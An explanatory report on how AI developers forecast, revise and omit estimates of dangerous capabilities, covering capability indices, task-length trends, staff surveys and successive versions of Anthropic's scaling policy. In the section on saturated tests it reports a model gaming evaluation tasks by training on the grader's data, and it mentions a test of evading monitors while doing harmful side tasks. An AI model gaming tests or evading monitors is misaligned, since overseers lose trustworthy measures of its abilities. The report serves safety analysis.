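# How AI developers report, revise and omit forecasts of dangerous capabilities

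## What counts as a projected capability estimate, and where it appears

A projected capability estimate is a statement that an AI model or its successor will probably gain an ability that the model does not yet show. AI developers base these estimates on trends, tests or the judgment of their staff. The estimates that matter for safety concern dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons, attacking computer systems or automating AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies publish documents on what their models can do in these areas. These documents mostly describe the model at hand, but some of the text concerns models that do not exist yet or that exist only inside the company.

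### Dangerous capabilities and the documents about them

Whether an ability is dangerous depends on who might use it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts a skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Advice on enriching uranium may help a state that already has a nuclear industry, but it does very little for a person without centrifuges. Writing a plan is also different from carrying it out. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, however, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. A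 usable estimate therefore needs an actor and an outcome, both of which are missing from a forecast such as "the next model will be much better at biology".

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which a developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Another covers models that can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams.

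Such a policy is a safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these frameworks as guidelines for foreseeing and managing risks, in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic's original policy matched each capability level with required protections, and that the company promised to pause if it could not have those protections ready before the next level. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on similar frameworks.

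Two other types of document report how actual models fare.

| Document | When it appears | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Standing policy, with occasional new versions | Company leadership; at Anthropic the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them | Staff who test models, outside researchers, regulators |
| System card (some developers say "model card") | With the release of a model | The developer's testing and safety staff | Customers, researchers, journalists |
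| Risk report | Every three to six months at Anthropic | In-house experts draft it; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it | The board, staff and some outside reviewers; the public gets a version with redactions, that is, with some text removed |

A system card covers one release, while Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses all the company's models together, including those it runs only internally, and considers its safeguards as well as the models' abilities. Each chapter on a risk has a part headed "Looking forward", but much of it covers plans for monitoring and better tests. The projections appear instead in threat descriptions, survey questions and the detailed wording of thresholds.

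### A score, a verdict and a forecast

A projected capability estimate concerns something that has not happened yet. For example, SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as recalling that, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, "we knew future models would be close to" its threshold for autonomous AI research. A measured result instead records what a model did on a test. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model and Anthropic's most capable in February 2026, scored 0.613 on an in-house suite of AI research tasks. A classification places a model above or below a threshold. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model it released in October, as meeting its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not its higher threshold for novel ones.

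A developer's classification of a present model can contain a projected estimate, so a search limited to statements about "future models" will miss some projections. The designer of the research suite had set 0.6 as the score below which Anthropic could find that a model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored above that threshold, but Anthropic still concluded that the model could not yet perform at that level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that most of the company's tests of autonomy were saturated, meaning that models scored too high on them for further gains to register. The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, who had to forecast whether Opus 4.6, given better tools and software around it, had a more than 50% chance of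 becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

### Four forms of projection

The survey question is an example of a dated or numerical forecast, the form that is easiest to check later. Capability thresholds can also involve numerical forecasts. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic can count its AI research threshold as crossed if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and if automated research is a plausible cause of much of it. A forecast alone can therefore meet the first condition. The company defines doubling as two years' worth of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in all. A doubled rate would then mean a gain of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single year.

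A verbal warning gives no date or number. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote, again about AI research, that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Nobody can later judge such a sentence right or wrong, because it doesn't specify what would make it false. Such warnings can still have consequences. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly beyond it, so that it would not have to rely only on increasingly subjective rule-outs.

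A warning margin is a gap between the level that triggers action and the level judged dangerous. It keeps a model from passing the dangerous level unnoticed between two rounds of testing. The width of the gap is itself a projection, because it has to exceed whatever a model could gain in the interval. Anthropic's first policy had a margin of sixfold scaling. In October 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had used observation and rough prediction instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025 contained a looser standard: the company could keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That is still a margin, but one whose width depends on judgment. (How developers extrapolate from one model to the next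 is a subject of its own.)

The least obvious form is a condition on an existing safety argument. A table in the February risk report pairs each of the argument's assumptions with findings that would undermine it for a later model. These include a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, and a new model whose initial training brings gains equal to a fivefold increase in computing power. Anthropic included these findings to state the limits of its argument and did not predict that either would happen.

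One assumption in the table was that progress would be gradual, with no single release a dramatic improvement. In April 2026 the company assessed its next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found a larger jump in capability than between earlier releases. It therefore gave less weight to the argument that a new model would resemble the old ones, and warned that the new assessment did not "trivially extend" to similar models after it. METR limited its agreement with the February conclusion to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and excluded Mythos Preview by name.

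### Why the estimate has to come early

Safeguards take months to build. In October 2024 Anthropic described protections its teams were still developing for models more capable than its existing ones: real-time filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring to back them up, and procedures for closing newly found ways around the filters. If a company starts this work only when a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, it will have a dangerous model for months without the safeguards it needs.

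Developers sometimes expect a capability to arrive before the safeguard could be ready. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it doubted whether isolated computer networks were feasible "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". The estimate is hedged, but it directly affects what the company should build first. Developers also need to prepare their arguments in advance. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, which had not crossed the relevant threshold, to practice making the kind of case it expected to need for models that would.

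The other reason is that developers use models internally before release, as Anthropic did with both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August 2026 the company had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that it did not intend to release. Exposure to a risk such as help with weapons usually begins at public release, but exposure to sabotage or runaway AI research begins when staff give the model their code. A system card published at release comes too late for these internal risks, and a sentence about "future models" may describe a model that staff already use.

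### Revised, softened, omitted

A revised estimate is one that changed between two versions of a text. A softened estimate is one that became weaker, for example through a lower probability or "may" in place of "will". An omitted estimate is one that the authors knew about but left out. Each of these findings needs different proof.

Revision is the easiest to establish because it takes only two dated versions or a changelog. Both exist for the Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). In the version first published on April 7, Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". In the April 10 revision, which has the same cover date, Anthropic claimed an achievable path only to "significant improvement", and only for the kinds of misbehaviour it had found in Mythos Preview.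 It disclosed this change in a changelog. Anthropic had also written that it saw no fundamental barriers to success, and the revision limits this claim to "current and near-future capability levels". The changelog entry does not mention that limit, so establishing the full extent of a revision requires comparing the texts.

The April changes made the document less reassuring, so they did not soften a warning. Showing that a revision softened a warning requires both versions and a reason to think the later one is weaker in substance. In February 2026 Anthropic changed a promise in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, from reports on "all future models" beyond a certain level to reports on "all future frontier models". Anthropic said the original promise, in the card for Opus 4.5, already had the narrower wording. If so, the commitment never shrank, although the edit looks like a retreat.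 In June Anthropic changed "low" to "very low" for alignment risk, the risk that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend, in the summary of the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It said the summary had not matched the body of the text. No public draft supports the suspicion that an earlier version had the higher rating throughout. When Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August, it did so in a new risk report and cited recent incidents during cybersecurity testing.

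A forecast can change meaning while its wording stays the same if the threshold it refers to changes. In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a threshold for models that significantly help capable teams towards novel weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. By July, version 3.4 required that the model be able to stand in for scarce specialists, but damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough. The route to harm had become narrower and the required harm smaller, so "the next model may cross this threshold" was not clearly a stronger or weaker claim in July than in February. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi worried about the narrower route. He also expected developers to alter a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. The change in wording is documented, but his expectation about motives is a suspicion.

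A claim of omission requires the most evidence, because it is a claim about what the authors knew. The proof has to come from an internal draft, a questionnaire, a message, a witness or a reviewer with access to unpublished material. For example, Anthropic had written that none of the participants in its staff survey believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR (2026), which had such access, reported that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR learned this from correspondence with Anthropic, and could not have learned it from the published sentence alone.

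A marked redaction is weaker evidence because it shows that text exists but not whether the text is a forecast. If an estimate is missing and no redaction is marked, that shows even less. The developer may have put the estimate in another document, expressed it as a condition instead of a prediction, or never made one. The last was roughly Anthropic's position in 2024, when its policy called for a sixfold margin that nobody at the company could predict with confidence.

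## How the estimates are made

To estimate when a model will cross a capability threshold, a forecaster needs the score of today's best model, the rate at which scores rise, and the score at which the danger begins. The current score is usually available, but the rate is debatable. Forecasters often have no figure for the danger level, because most thresholds describe what a model could do in the world, and nobody knows exactly which test score corresponds to that.

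### A trend line on a capability index

A single benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) doesn't make a good ruler for long, because models outgrow it. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. It does this with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to put candidates and questions on one scale. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores under this rule:

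expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A model does not have to take every test, but its error bars are wider if it takes only a few.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), called the Anthropic ECI or AECI. It uses data on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

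To measure the trend, Anthropic takes the best-scoring setup of each of its models and leaves out any model that did not beat its predecessors. It fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen break and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that scores are rising twice as fast as before. Once a forecaster has a slope, the crossing date on a linear index is simple:

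crossing date = today + (threshold − current score) / rate of gain

In a hypothetical case, a model scores 150 points and scores are rising by 15 points a year, so a threshold of 165 is a year away. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models served as the break in the trend. If progress in the hypothetical case sped up by the same factor, the choice of break alone would 
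determine whether the threshold was six and a half months away, at 1.86 times the old rate, or less than three months away, at 4.3 times.

Anthropic checked how fragile its result was by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also repeated the calculation as of each past release to see whether every new model seems like a turning point when it first appears. The greatest remaining uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. The old trend line, up to Claude Opus 4.6, was also based on only eight models. It rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, a public model released after Mythos Preview, scored only about one point above that line. Anyone who had extended the steeper slope to Opus 4.7 would have overestimated the model.

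A more basic problem is that the index measures general ability, and no point on it corresponds to helping with a pathogen or taking over a network. Anthropic uses the index for the one threshold defined as a rate, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Even there, the index can only reflect what earlier models contributed to building Mythos Preview, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors. Anthropic therefore treats a steady trend as good evidence that AI is not speeding up progress, and a bend in the trend as a reason to investigate. This is a sensible use of the index, but it doesn't predict when the threshold will be reached.

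### The length of tasks

METR measures models in units of human working time. It collects tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, runs the model on them, and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β(log2 t − log2 h)))

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and log2 counts doublings. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also reads an 80% horizon off the same curve. If β were 0.6, the 80% horizon would be only about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Which horizon matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can try again after a failure may need only 50% reliability, but a company that hands over its research to a model without checking the results needs much more.

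If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, then

crossing date = today + doubling time × log2(target length / current length)

Suppose a model can handle 5-hour tasks and the level of concern is 160 hours, or four working weeks. That level is 32 times as long, which is five doublings. Models would reach it in 20 months if the doubling time is four months, and in 35 months if it is seven. METR found a doubling time of roughly seven months for 2019 to 2024, but a forecaster who thinks progress has accelerated since then might choose four. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings, so each month of error here moves the date by five months. Errors in the starting point matter less. If the true horizon today were 10 hours instead of 5, models would reach the level of concern one doubling sooner.

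The curve is least reliable for long tasks, which matter most to the forecast. METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31. A 160-hour target lies far beyond most of the evidence. The tasks are also mainly in software, because success there is easy to check, and a long horizon in software is weak evidence of whether a model can guide someone through months of failed laboratory work.

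### Training compute

For years the simplest guide to the next model was the amount of computing power that would go into it. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, a model learns to predict text. Its average error, called the loss, falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute grows:

loss = E + k × compute^(−α)

E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and researchers estimate k and α from smaller training runs. A forecaster calculates the expected loss from the planned compute, then infers from past models what abilities a model with that loss will have. This inference has become unreliable because developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning. This later stage trains the model on tasks such as coding and can greatly raise its abilities without changing the pretraining loss.

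Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on this on December 4, 2026, in answer to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for a common limit on pretraining loss. These are the values for four OpenAI models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
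| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 would be the most advanced of the four if judged by loss alone, but it scores 12 points below o3 on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Training compute also stopped following its earlier trend. Each GPT release had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor. Kaplan added that most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A forecaster who had extended the trend would have overestimated compute, and would then have had to explain why capabilities kept rising anyway.

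This is partly why a warning margin set in multiples of compute, like the sixfold one in Anthropic's first policy, is hard to apply. The forecaster has to convert better algorithms and more reinforcement learning into an equivalent amount of compute. That conversion requires a measure of capability, so the forecaster again needs an index.

### Three models on CoBench

CoBench, an internal test described in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, looks ideal for extrapolation because it has both scores and a danger level. It tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers have already solved. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its research staff.

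Model 2 is therefore 22.2 points short. It improved on Mythos Preview by 8 points and on Mythos 5 by 12.5, so the remaining gap is 2.8 times the first gain and 1.8 times the second. If later models improved by similar amounts, a full substitute would be two or three models away.

The data can't support that. Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points below Mythos Preview, a gap between two closely related models that is more than half the size of the smaller step and in the wrong direction. That step may also be inflated because Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. This keeps the test hard, but it removes some of Mythos Preview's best results without removing any of Model 2's particular strengths.

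Extrapolating percentages in a straight line is also unreliable, because the last problems on a test are usually the hardest. On the logistic scale that the capability indices use, the same gap is 3.7 steps from Mythos Preview or 2.4 from Mythos 5. Converting steps to time requires an assumption about how long each step takes. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, and the August report covers events up to July 15. If the first step took that whole period, about 20 weeks, then 2.8 steps would take roughly 13 months. If Model 2 was ready in half the time, the estimate would also halve.

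On the AECI, by contrast, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. He suspects that the index underrates the model, because Anthropic may have built it for internal research and not given it the full range of general skills. That could well be right, but the two measures still give different sizes for the latest step, even before anyone extrapolates from it.

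The 85% boundary is Anthropic's judgment, not a measurement, of what full substitution would look like on a test of diagnosis. Research also involves choosing the problems, and a model could reach 85% on CoBench but still be bad at choosing them.

### What saturated tests do to a trend

CoBench exists partly because older tests stopped distinguishing between strong models. The formula behind the ECI shows how this happens. With a steepness of 0.2, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, one 20 points above it 98%, and one 30 points above it 99.8%. The second and third models are also 10 points apart, but their scores differ by less than two percentage points, which is easily lost in noise.

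Mythos Preview saturated most of its tests. On one research task, it sped up a small program by a factor of 399, and Anthropic had equated a factor of 300 with 40 hours of expert work. It also passed the rule-out thresholds on nearly all the other tests. Anthropic concluded that the suite "no longer provides evidence that capabilities are short of the thresholds of interest", and stopped reporting the tasks with a maximum score because they did not distinguish between recent models. Most of the benchmarks in the AECI were also too easy for the model, which widened the error bars on the newest point in the trend, the one that matters most to a forecast. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research were still saturated that month, and that Anthropic had grown less sure of its "low" risk rating.

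A saturated test still gives a lower bound on capability, but if a forecaster keeps using it, progress seems to level off just as models pass the top of the test. If a developer replaces it with a harder one, the forecaster has to start again with two or three data points, as with CoBench.

High scores need checking as well. Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat on the research tasks. In one case it trained its forecasting program on the data that the grader would use. Anthropic excluded such runs from the final scores. It also found a bug that had limited how much text some models could work with at once, and retested Opus 4.6. Such problems are ordinary, but when a trend has only eight points, one bad score can move the forecast by months.

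### From tests to people

When tests can no longer settle whether a model has a capability, developers ask their staff. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees. One thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. If the 18 had been a random sample, the share of the company who agreed with those four could have been anywhere from about 9% to 45%. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had in the earlier survey on Claude Opus 4.6, but it did not do so this time. The final decision rested on a qualitative judgment by the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic described such a judgment as "inherently difficult" to set out for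 others to check.

The company also tried to turn staff impressions into a rate. Its technical employees reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, with wide variation. Research does not speed up by the same factor, since good ideas still need scarce computing power for large experiments. Anthropic used an estimate of elasticity, which describes how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. A simple version is:

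progress multiplier = productivity multiplier ^ elasticity

Anthropic gave no value for the elasticity, but wrote that progress would double only if productivity rose by a factor of about 40, roughly ten times the reported gain. Under the simple formula, that implies an elasticity of 0.19, so the fourfold productivity gain yields progress at about 1.3 times the normal speed. This result depends on an elasticity that is hard to measure and on employees' sense of how slow they would be without a tool they use every day. If the elasticity were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would have doubled the rate of progress.

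Staff impressions also change. In the first weeks of internal use, several people credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller or less independent than it had seemed. In some cases, the model had carefully carried out an approach that a person had specified. A survey during those weeks might have produced more alarming results than one two months later.

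Companies can also go to outside forecasters, who have less information but no stake in the release. Google DeepMind hired professional forecasters for *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024), which tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion, cyberattack, self-proliferation (spreading and sustaining itself without human help) and reasoning about itself. The forecasters predicted when a model would first score highly on each set of tests, and their median dates ran from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability. The early end of that range looks about right for cyberattack, since by April 2026 Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems on its own. But the forecasts were about scores on DeepMind's tests, so success elsewhere doesn't show whether they were correct.

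In a more recent example, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's staff did not expect a substantial speed-up either. METR then studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the rate of progress had about doubled. That figure is not quite comparable with Greenblatt's, because it also includes gains with other causes. Even so, both Greenblatt and METR guessed too low, though they are among the best-informed outsiders.

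### Whether evaluations can forecast at all

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted roughly this. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish what a model can do, but not what it cannot do or what its successors will do. As evidence that tests cannot establish upper limits, it cites GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one study. Another team raised that to 71% on a single attempt and 100% on repeated attempts by improving the software around the same model. In a similar case from Anthropic's research suite, Opus 4.6 sped up a program by a factor of 190 with the standard software and 427 with an experimental version, which is more than Mythos Preview achieved with the standard one.

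One argument about forecasting starts from how safety frameworks are supposed to work. Developers test for precursors, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. If the precursor is absent, they assume they can keep scaling until the next test. This approach works only if precursors exist, can be measured, and appear early enough.

Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways that a precursor ability can fail to give warning of a dangerous one. The gap between the two may be smaller than expected, so that a model crosses it between tests. Or both abilities may appear together, for instance because the same improvement produces both. Tests before release can still catch abilities that people might misuse, but not risks that begin with internal use.

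Forecasts can be useful even if none is robust. A company deciding when to start work on a safeguard doesn't need an exact date. If the safeguard takes a year to build and the plausible crossing dates run from six months to three years away, the company should start now despite the wide range. More frequent tests also reduce the first problem. Anthropic evaluates snapshots of a model during training, and early signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable led the company to hold a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, the first time it had done so. A composite index doesn't depend on any single precursor, so it would register a general jump in capability even if nobody had thought of the right warning test.

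The reply doesn't address the second problem, though. The early signs for Mythos Preview pointed to strong general ability, but only tests of the model itself revealed the leap in hacking skill that led Anthropic to decide against a wide release. A company can infer from a trend line that its next model will probably be much stronger, but not which dangerous ability will come with the extra strength. Barnett and Thiergart are right about forecasts of specific capabilities, which most thresholds require.

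### The trend in late 2026

Evidence about the general rate of progress became much better in the autumn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is METR's most detailed study of progress at a developer. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, compute figures and forecasts for future models, and interviewed its researchers. This description of their work comes from METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

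Its central finding was that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi reports that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. For example, if developers would reach a capability threshold in one year at the old rate, they would reach it in six months at twice that rate, with a range of four months to a little over nine. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

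Including unreleased models helped raise an estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to about 1.9. It also made it much harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed, which was a possible reading with public models alone. An outsider who fits a line to released models is therefore using a sample the company selected, and in this case that sample made progress look slower than it was.

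Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised an analysis of where the company stood in relation to its policy. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence from the public, so outsiders cannot yet settle the disagreement.

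Developers have also begun to report how much research their models do, which is a more direct measure than benchmark scores. According to Anthropic figures reported in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and taken some part in more than 90%. These figures provide a baseline but do not yet show a trend.

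In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argued for telling the public how models drive research inside the companies that build them. The subject bears directly on OpenAI's plans because the company aims to build an automated AI researcher.

Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is harder to reconcile with the company's other public statements. The report, published in October, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. The company's internal index, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 1, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. These figures come from the Russian news story *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), which adds that the report relied on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. Argon itself scored above the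 trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. The same week, Google co-founder Sergey Brin claimed that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, in which models help to build their successors.

Six weeks later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, agreed with Brin. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models. The company had more models to go on by then, so it may have learned something in the meantime. Or the two statements may be about different things. A model can contribute a great deal to its successor while overall progress stays near its old pace, if the easy gains are running out at the same time. The interview included no measurement that would show which explanation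 is right.

The October figures are also less reassuring than "not significant" suggests. The later rate is 30% higher than the earlier one, which matches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, although the two indices use different tests and units. With only about half a year of data after the break, a test could easily miss a real speed-up of that size. Estimates also depend on which models are compared. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complains that the report compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. A forecaster who measured progress from those pairs would get a different rate from each.

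## What companies' own policies require them to forecast

Most of the forecasts described so far are voluntary. Developers' safety frameworks mainly require them to decide whether an existing model meets a capability threshold. Only a few passages call for a judgment about later models, and these are easy to overlook because they are usually part of a definition or a testing schedule. They also change often. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026.

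### Anthropic's policy since July 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires each risk report to include evidence about the models' capabilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Under "Looking forward", staff must outline how they will keep monitoring and reducing the risks. They do not have to estimate what the next model will be able to do.

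The threshold for automated AI research does require a judgment about the future. Anthropic counts it as met if the company can "observe or expect" the doubling of AI progress described earlier, or if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The words "or expect" were decisive in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

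A benchmark trend bends upward only after the research that caused the bend is over, so a company that waits for the data will choose its safeguards too late. Letting expectations count toward the threshold can avoid this delay, but it also lets Anthropic declare the threshold met or unmet based on forecasts that outsiders cannot see.

It is also unclear what follows when a forecast alone meets the threshold. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold. But the day before the November filing, the company concluded in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. On a literal reading, Anthropic can meet the threshold without any model that triggers the review. It probably did not intend this, since it wrote that the threshold should match its definition of the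 models that need review.

Anthropic's policy contains two other forecasting duties, both conditional. One applies if the company decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small. Anthropic must then publish what it knows about how its "current and future model capabilities" compare with those of competitors. This is the only explicit instruction to discuss future models' capabilities in a risk report.

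The other is a promise to delay development as needed if Anthropic has, or "will imminently develop", a model above the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Applying this requires the company to forecast its rivals' progress as well as its own, and it admits that it will often lack the information. The promise therefore doesn't apply when Anthropic is unsure of its lead.

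### The forecasts that Anthropic used to require

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, tied testing to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic had to test a model after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements made after initial training. The policy combined this schedule with the sixfold warning margin described earlier. If a model fell just short of the level that triggers action, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next scheduled test, and the dangerous level would still be a factor of 1.5 away (6 / 4). This calculation works if dangerous capabilities grow in step with effective compute, but Anthropic could not show that they do.

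Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also disclosed that its latest round of testing under the old rule had been three days late. The new version dropped the sixfold margin and a rule about using 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its full abilities.

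Anthropic replaced the margin with a requirement for what its changelog calls "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect a model's capabilities and its results on the same tasks. The body of the policy called these "informal forecasts" and required them to look ahead to the next expected round of comprehensive testing. This was the clearest forecasting duty Anthropic has had, because it applied to every comprehensive assessment, whether or not the model looked dangerous, and concerned results that the next round could confirm or refute. But because the forecasts were informal, staff did not have to give a probability and could satisfy the rule with a sentence that nobody could score.

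Anthropic abandoned another early-warning promise in version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025. The company sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and in 2023 it promised to define each level before building models that needed the level below. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, this promise covered "warning sign evaluations" as well as thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, its policy had no detailed warning tests for ASL-4.

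An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company later pointed out that it had high-level thresholds for ASL-4. But without a warning test, a forecaster knows where the danger begins and cannot measure how close a model is to that point. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so defining a complete next level in advance made the policy needlessly complex. This justifies dropping the levels, but it does not explain why the company could not write a warning test for each threshold.

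Version 3.4 contains neither the fourfold interval nor the informal forecasts. Anthropic publishes risk reports on a fixed schedule, and must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed. Anthropic also wrote that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

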